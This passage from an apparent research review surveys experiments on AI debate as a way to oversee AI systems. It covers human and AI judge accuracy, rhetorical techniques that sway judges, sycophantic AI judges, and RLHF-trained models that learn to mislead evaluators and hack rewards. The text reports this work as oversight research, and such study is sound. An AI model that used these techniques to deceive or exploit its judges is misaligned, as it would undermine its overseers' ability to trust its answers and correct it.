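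In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, the debating model wrote 16 drafts, and an automated selector chose the one most likely to persuade. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate, compared with at least 89% for people who can read the whole story. Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing a model that had read the story, and adding an opponent contributed another ten points. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

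The New York researchers had also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no benefit from adding an opponent (judge accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as the human debaters and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, which left an opponent little to add. Judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

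Both experiments had a way to verify quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. The instructions told judges to trust only verified quotations.

This tool lets a judge check only whether certain words appear in the source. She still depends on the opponent to show whether the words mean what the debater says, and to quote the next page if it contradicts them. At least for quotations, the tool therefore comes close to meeting the condition that Milgrom and Roberts set for rivalry to work, because a debater can choose quotations selectively but can't invent them.

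In the speed-camera thread, a critic could use such a tool to prove which years the appendix covers, but the councillor would still have to recognise that those are the wrong years.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right. They tested debates without quotations only on an AI judge, which became less accurate, so they did not measure how much verified quotations help human judges.

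Two causes of mistaken verdicts in the human debates match factors in the detection-rate formula. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* classified about two dozen mistakes, allowing more than one cause for each. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, a failure of *d*, the critic's chance of finding the flaw. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge overlooked it, a failure of *r*. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had answered the other.

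### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no reason to favour either answer beforehand, but people often do on public questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose as judges 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They asked the judges about 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

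A person's general view did not always lead to the right answer on a specific claim. For instance, someone who thinks masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start.

Each judge said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

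| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The sceptics' figure could easily be due to chance, and Rahman and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference between the groups. The gap among mainstream judges was large partly because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

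A single adviser, or consultant, often talked judges out of correct answers. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge gave up the right answer in 51% of them. When a consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who had started with the wrong one, the judge switched 75% of the time, so true arguments had some advantage even without an opponent. Mainstream judges lost a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

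### Claims with nothing to quote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. Its human experiments had 507 participants, recruited online and told not to look anything up. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three short statements.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic air travel in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In a sample debate, one side points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which a judge who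 has never heard of Concorde has no way to check. The other side replies that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet.

Before the debate, participants answered a general question, such as whether anyone has developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

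Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Because more people started out wrong, random switching would also have favoured the true statement, but only by about 14 to 9. The improvement was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

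Consultancy changed more minds, but not consistently toward the true statement. Of 80 participants, 16 switched to it and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who judged a debate.

The result is good evidence that these debates moved judges towards the truth, but weaker evidence of how accurate the judges were afterwards. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The gap of about nine points in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The comparison of how judges changed their minds is more informative.

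People who had answered the general question wrongly improved most, from 20% to 44%, but still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Those who had answered it correctly went from 62% to 70%. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither change was significant on its own.

The researchers also asked 89 other participants to read one debate and then answer a question on a different aspect of the same technology. About 58% answered correctly, compared with 51% on the original question beforehand. If that difference is real, people learned something general from the debate, but 58% was not significantly better than guessing. No outside experts checked the statements, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible.

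Judges were right 58% of the time in the technology debates and 88% of the time in the hidden-text experiment with AI debaters. The verified quotations in the hidden-text experiment could explain the difference, but so could practice. Khan and colleagues trained their judges, dropped the weaker ones and gave the rest weeks of experience, while participants in the technology debates judged only one debate each. The technology debates were also shorter. No experiment described here varied these conditions one at a time, so the 30-point difference can't be credited to the quotation tool alone.

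### Juries of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether several judges do better than one. It took people who had separately read the same debate and combined their answers afterwards into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

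The highest accuracy any method reached in the human part of the study was 65.3%, or 47 correct groups out of 72, only two more than simple voting. The gain from simple voting is about what would be expected from independent judges. If three such judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority is right about 62% of the time. Reaching 95% would take roughly a hundred of them, and may be impossible if the same misleading argument fools many judges.

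Group discussion did not make judges more accurate. After reading a debate, other participants discussed it in online groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion helped in the experiments with Wason's card puzzle because someone who had found the answer could demonstrate it to the others, but no one in the debate groups could demonstrate what American aviation policy had been in the 1970s.

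The study also found that in panels of copies of a single AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, minorities with the right answer gave way more often than minorities with the wrong one. Panels of different AI models showed the opposite pattern. Among people, seven abandoned the right answer during discussion and six adopted it.

### Rhetorical techniques in detective stories

In the experiments so far, both debaters had similar instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gave one side a rhetorical advantage. AI systems debated who was guilty in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers had suspected. Both sides had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The judges had not read the stories.

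Each debate had six turns. Both sides first presented facts, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The researchers wrote an ordinary version for each story and then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring*: organising the argument around the facts that side had presented first.
- *Verbosity*: using far more words and detail than the argument needs.
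- *Jargon*: using legal or forensic language that adds no substance.
- *Fallacy*: relying repeatedly on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

The researchers applied each technique to each side in two versions. With the ordinary debate, that made 17 debates per story, or 68 in all. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of judges' votes when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent used one. Changing which side used a technique therefore shifted the vote by about 17 points, or 8.6 points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) in each direction from the midpoint. The estimates for the four techniques ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment supports an overall effect but doesn't show which techniques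 caused it.

How the researchers selected the debates probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. They tested each rewritten debate on six AI models before showing it to people, and regenerated it unless it moved at least one model towards the side using the technique and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of texts that had already swayed an AI judge.

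The opponent also had no chance to react. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns and left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate. If the rewritten side used a false dilemma, the opponent's reply still answered the original argument and could not point out the fallacy. In a live debate, a good critic might do so and win back some of the lost votes. The experiment shows that judges respond to these techniques when nobody points them out, as people did to the false claims in the one-sided persuasion experiments.

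Judges rarely noticed the techniques. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had seen bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly identified which side had used a technique. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who had read a rewritten debate. Spotting a technique may have protected them, but people who already disagreed with a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

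Overall, judges named the culprit in only about 52% of debates, and in about half of the ordinary ones. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so these results don't show that debate is useless. People might have done worse if they had heard only one side or read just the basic facts.

Accuracy was higher when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the pair in which that side spoke second may have been harder.

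One of the stories shows how a judge can go wrong without believing anything false. A diamond necklace disappears at a party. One guest wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet, and another wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The dents point to the thief, but several judges decided that the pockets had given the other guest a better opportunity. Among the judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Judges had to decide which of two true facts mattered more, and a verified quotation would not have settled that.

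### What one verdict is worth

Debate can move people towards the truth on average and still leave any single verdict unreliable. Suppose a judge is right 58% of the time, roughly the figure from the technology debates, and is equally accurate for true and false claims. A true claim then wins 58% of the time and a false one wins 42% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a win is 58/42, or about 1.4. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 58% after it wins, and a reader who gave it a 10% chance should raise that to 13%.

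The table compares this judge with more accurate ones. It assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever side is right, and that the reader's starting belief is not based on the same evidence as the verdict.

| Accuracy of the verdict | Likelihood ratio of a win | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (one judge, technology claims) | 1.4 | 13% | 58% | 93% |
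| 65% (weighted vote of three, same claims) | 1.9 | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| 70% (one judge, COVID-19 claims) | 2.3 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 88% (one judge, hidden text) | 7.3 | 45% | 88% | 99% |

A win in the hidden-text setting is strong evidence, while a win in the technology debates barely changes a reader's mind.

Over 1,000 debates, the same 58% rate would give the honest side about 580 wins, far more than luck would explain. A developer who trains AI systems on thousands of verdicts could therefore reward honesty on average even with mediocre judges, as long as the debaters don't learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. A user who has to act on one verdict can't average out the errors this way.

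Rhetorical techniques can make a single verdict less reliable without changing average accuracy. As a rough illustration, we can apply the 8.6-point shift from the detective stories to the judge who is right 58% of the time. That judge would be right about 67% of the time if only the honest side used the techniques, and about 49% of the time, no better than chance, if only the dishonest side did. If each case is equally common, average accuracy stays at 58%. If dishonest debaters use the techniques more often, perhaps because they have less evidence to offer, average accuracy falls too.

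Relying only on verdicts the judge was confident in worked well in the hidden-text setting. When Khan and colleagues excluded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. In the technology debates, the same cut-off raised accuracy from about 61% to 74% in a sample that combined two groups of judges.

Judges' confidence was less useful in other experiments. Rahman and colleagues scored it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335). In the detective stories, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

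## Debate experiments with AI judges

Training by debate would rely mostly on AI judges, which also let researchers run thousands of debates cheaply. In these experiments, a weaker model usually judges stronger ones. So far, debate has made some of these judges more accurate and others less accurate.

### The first results, in 2024

Khan and colleagues showed their hidden-text debates to AI judges as well as to people. Their strongest AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, picked the right answer 48% of the time from the question alone, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. It scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between seeing only the question and seeing the full text. A win before this judge has a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 7 for the human judges in the same study.

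The AI judges had faults that the human judges mostly lacked. They favoured longer arguments, even weak ones, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They also sometimes believed unverified quotations, against their instructions. Khan and colleagues revised the instructions to reduce this.

The judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Any argument gave the debater with the wrong answer a chance to explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make a debate easier for people to follow and because real AI systems would use them.

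The experiments also included 20 versions of the debaters. When each version argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with more persuasive versions, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

These gains depended on hiding the story from the judge. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard question sets, with nothing hidden. Debate did worse than the best non-debate method on nine of them. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4.

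*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering without help unless the debaters could see information the judge could not.

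Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after listening to a consultant who is wrong half the time, and 70% after a debate. Debate then improves accuracy by ten points compared with consultancy, but not at all compared with the judge working alone.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which require a solver to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A computer can check the answers to both.

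The proposer writes a solution. The critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, there is no critic and the proposer defends its own solution. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers, where a model may have to defend an answer it would judge wrong.

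Elasky and colleagues score judges by *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they combine how often it is right when the judge gives it with the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. They then average the two scores. A judge that accepts every solution when 60% are correct has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5 out of 100, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

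The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, and how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. Each range covers two versions, one with the full exchange and one with only the opening statements.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, critic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
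| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Of the five differences, only the three large gains are statistically significant. Simpler instructions for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

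Macro-F1 can mislead in this comparison because debate could raise it just by making the judge accept fewer solutions. When 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of all solutions at random scores 44, and one who accepts half at random scores 49. However, the error rates suggest that debate did help the judge tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected barely changed.

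Accepting a wrong solution is the worse error in training, because it rewards the wrong solution. One-sided advocacy made judges more willing to accept the proposer's answer whether or not it was right. In debate, the critic gave judges something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant to match the extra computing that debate uses, but debate still did better.

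### The critic must know more than the judge

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said.

The *critic–judge gap* is the critic's macro-F1 minus that of a judge that had seen only the problem and the proposed solution. The gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairings. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so the judge had almost nothing to learn from the critic there.

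In two of the five pairings, the critic didn't help because the judge could check solutions about as well as the critic could. People often justify AI critics by pointing out that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but relying on that alone would have led to the wrong prediction that the critic would help in all five pairings. All five debating models found checking easier, since they solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but could judge 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

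A critic is useful to a judge only if the critic's chance of finding a flaw (*d* in the detection-rate formula) is higher than the judge's chance of finding it alone. A councillor who knew as much about road statistics as her critics would learn little from their comments.

### Checking a critic or summarising one

Suppose a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge can check this by tracing what the program does with that input. A judge who instead summarises the debate writes that the critic raised a concern about unusual inputs and the proposer responded, then decides which of them sounds more credible.

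Elasky and colleagues read judges' responses to see whether the judges did their own checking. With a critic present, judges in the successful pairings did so in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, compared with 16% to 53% in the other two pairings. The judges in those two pairings had checked much more often without a critic, so the critic seems to have replaced some of their own checking.

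The amount of checking fell by tens of percentage points in these two pairings, but the judges' overall scores hardly changed. This makes sense if the critic was about as reliable as the judge, since relying on the critic would then have little effect on accuracy. Relying on a worse critic would presumably have made the judge less accurate.

These rates cover only correct verdicts, and those for the programming problems come from about 20 sampled transcripts per type of verdict. They also don't show how much the checking achieved. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic. If their checks had exposed many of the critic's mistakes, they should have scored higher than the critic. The judges may have confirmed good criticisms without noticing bad ones, or missed the same flaws as the critic. Most of the critics' errors were failures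 to object to a wrong solution, which left the judge with no objection to check.

The proposer, critic and judge may share blind spots, because in every pairing the critic was a copy of the proposer and the judge came from the same developer.

### Rebuttals changed almost no verdicts

Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. In the other two pairings, debate gave no improvement with or without rebuttals. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that, in debates about hidden texts, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate as debates went on.

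Elasky and colleagues suggest judging answers with a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge reads both. They don't extend this suggestion to training, where rebuttals may have other uses.

The 2018 proposal relies on replies to protect correct answers from mistaken objections. In these experiments replies made almost no difference, which counts against that part of the argument for debate. This was perhaps because critics rarely invented objections. They were free to agree with the proposer and gained nothing from a false objection. Replies could matter much more when a critic wins by discrediting a correct answer.

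How much a proposer's claim to have rebutted a criticism should count also depends on whether the judge can test that criticism. A judge who has already tested it on the program doesn't need the proposer's answer, but the councillor can't run such a test and has to rely more on the reply.

### An audit before use

Since debate may be useless with a particular critic and judge, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the pair in advance on the kind of task they will face:

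1. Collect solutions whose correctness is already known.
2. Ask the critic and the judge, separately, to mark each solution as correct or incorrect.
3. Continue only if the critic does clearly better.
4. Let the judge read the critic's statements, and look at its responses to see whether it tests them or only repeats them.

This takes much less work than building a complete debate system and finding out later that it adds nothing. The first step is difficult because nobody may have a reliable set of answers to questions such as whether a research plan is sound. Even programming benchmarks have mistakes in their answer keys. While running debates on BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found that some of its tests did not match the problem descriptions, and they built a corrected version.

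The evidence for the audit is also weak. Of the five pairings, three succeeded and two failed, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking all three successes above both failures. Elasky and colleagues considered several measures, which makes a lucky match more likely. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. For these reasons, the paper presents the critic–judge gap as a hypothesis.

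### Judges that already know the answer

The technology debates that helped human judges had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows how often the AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* picked the true statement.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
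| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After debate, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, was fairly accurate before the debate, but its accuracy then fell sharply, to no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a statistically significant decline after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

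Most of these models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate was more likely to lower their accuracy than to raise it much. The human judges started with far lower accuracy and had much more room to improve. The paper also suggests that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, because a judge nearly as capable learns little from them and a much weaker one can't evaluate their arguments. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, but neither experiment isolated the effect of the difference in ability.

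The researchers told some AI judges to hold a false general view of the technology, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. These judges were to answer from that view but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement in 13% of cases before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. A judge that kept the false view may have found the arguments weak, or may have just been following the instruction to answer from that view.

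Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that drew on different models, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied instructions about their backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the different models.

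### Debaters who both expect to win

The 2018 proposal lets a debate run until one side gives up, which works only if debaters can tell when they are losing. Prasad and Nguyen tested whether they can in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). Ten AI models argued 60 three-round debates about public policy and privately estimated their chance of winning after each round.

Since one side wins each debate, the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%. But the average estimate started at 73% and rose to 83% by the last round, as the debaters heard their opponents' arguments. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher.

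Models that debated identical copies of themselves also became more confident of winning, from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57% during the debate.

A debater like this will seldom concede, so its refusal to do so is almost no evidence that it has a good answer to the latest objection. A concession would be more informative because it is rare. The debaters' confidence is similarly weak evidence for a judge who uses it to choose between them. AI judges also estimate their own reliability poorly. Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo consistently overconfident in its verdicts, while people judging the same debates were underconfident. Discarding an AI judge's less confident verdicts therefore removes fewer of its errors.

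AI debaters do sometimes give up, but because developers train them to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer would often concede or point out the flaw in their own case. These concessions make the judge look better than it is. If the debater with the wrong answer always confessed, the judge would be right every time, and the experiment would not test how debate handles a system willing to deceive. Khan and colleagues chose questions with plausible wrong answers and adjusted their instructions to make concessions rarer.

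A milder form of this may remain even when models argue as instructed. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an October 2025 paper by many of the researchers behind the technology debates, first recorded which side each model preferred on questions of opinion with no agreed answer. Models were more persuasive when they defended the side they preferred, although their arguments for the other side received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons.

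Debaters' advantage in arguing for what they believe favors true answers when the model's beliefs are mostly true, even if the debate rules don't. But it also favors any false answer the model sincerely believes. Self-play doesn't remove this advantage, because both debaters are copies of the same model, so one of them is always arguing against its own belief.

When the models could choose a side and had a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side over their own. So letting debaters pick their position doesn't guarantee that they will defend what they believe. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. The later experiments on technology claims avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time.

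### AI judges in simulated trials

Courts have studied a version of this problem for centuries, because judges must hear advocates without letting the better speaker win by skill alone. Some courts are now trying AI tools. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI in their work.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether arguments can sway an AI judge's verdict. The study found that they can, "sometimes to a striking degree" (The Irish Times, *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, June 2026). It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model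 with different settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side, and named the winner.

The study measured how much the result depended on who wrote the arguments, because these cases have no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy. Each advocate argued for both sides of each case over many trials. If only the merits counted, any advocate should win about half the time. The study defines *persuadability* as the distance between an advocate's actual win rate and one half. If one advocate beats another in 75% of trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is 0.25.

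Every judge was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A win before such a judge may be weak evidence that the winner had the better case. Suppose a strong advocate facing a weak one wins 95% of the time with the better case and 85% of the time with the worse one. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and raises the probability that the strong advocate had the better case from 50% to 53%. Self-play avoids the most unequal contests, but a developer who pairs a strong proposer with a weaker critic to save money would reintroduce them.

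Low persuadability can be a bad sign, since a judge that tossed a coin would score zero. GPT-5-nano, a small model run with almost no reasoning, had the lowest score in the study, but 58% of its verdicts changed when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides. It seems to have resisted the better advocate because it could not tell which arguments were better.

Among the other judges, reversing the order changed 11% to 38% of verdicts. The order did not cause all of these changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 11%, but it also departed from its usual verdict about one time in ten when it read no arguments, so random variation could explain most of its changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning allowances, almost always gave the same verdict when it read no arguments, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Anyone using an AI judge could run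 each case in both orders and set aside the verdicts that conflict.

Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then read a single argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less than a fifth of the time, while most of the smaller models did so at least 70% of the time. GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82% of the time, although it had seemed very hard to persuade when it heard two advocates.

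In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning allowance changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read the opposing argument afresh, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. A debate has two advocates on opposite sides, so the judge has no single user to agree with. An opponent's presence may therefore help protect an AI judge, regardless of what the opponent says.

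Judges should respond to better arguments, so the study also examined what persuaded them. In some trials, an advocate received a summary of the points made in the real case and argued against a copy of itself without one. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Legal substance therefore had some effect, though only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own. The Qwen models also favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

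Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges had. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 90 by guessing, so we can't tell from their choices whether the AI judges were responding to the right things.

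## What happens when AI systems are trained to win over a judge

The advocates in those simulated trials were ordinary AI models that nobody had trained to win over those particular judges. The 2018 debate proposal would train models to win over their judge. Training makes a system repeat whatever won, so its arguments change in response to the judge, and a detection rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

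Suppose half of an AI system's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. The judge rejects 80% of ordinary wrong answers, but only 10% of wrong answers written in one particular style. Before training, the system uses that style for 2% of its wrong answers, so the judge rejects about 79% of all wrong answers, and 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. Training favours the style because the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers written in it, compared with 20% of other wrong answers. Once the system uses the style for 90% of its wrong answers, the judge rejects only 17% of all wrong answers. If half of the system's answers are still correct, only 53% of the answers the judge accepts are correct.

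The judge is the same throughout, but its earlier verdicts filter the arguments it sees later, which is a selection effect. Planting errors before training would have given little warning, because only about two in every hundred would have been in the style that later mattered.

### Training with and without an opponent

Researchers first saw this problem in systems trained on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues concluded that the usual training reward taught models to exploit weaknesses in human evaluators and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. To test whether an imperfect reward was to blame, they also trained models on true labels, rewarding answers to questions only if they were correct and programs only if they passed every test.

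The models trained on true labels became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, this training had not improved the models' explanations, and evaluators who found an explanation unconvincing tended to say they were unsure. A correct answer can therefore fail to win approval because the model was not trained to argue for it. Training on approval gets more wrong answers approved, and training on correctness alone can leave correct answers too poorly argued to win approval, either of which makes approval weaker evidence of correctness.

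Those models had no opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared training with and without one. The study trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in the hidden-text setting with short stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned to imitate human verdicts. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

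By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages, up from 31% at the start. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters to improve it. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, winning the judge's agreement 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

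The debaters learned to quote 96% more words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters who did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had probably learned what worked on the judge used in training.

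This is encouraging for debate, but the gain was only four points, and the judge could check quotations. The only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate.

### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text and instead used a less capable judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the measure of success, so judge hacking is one form of it.

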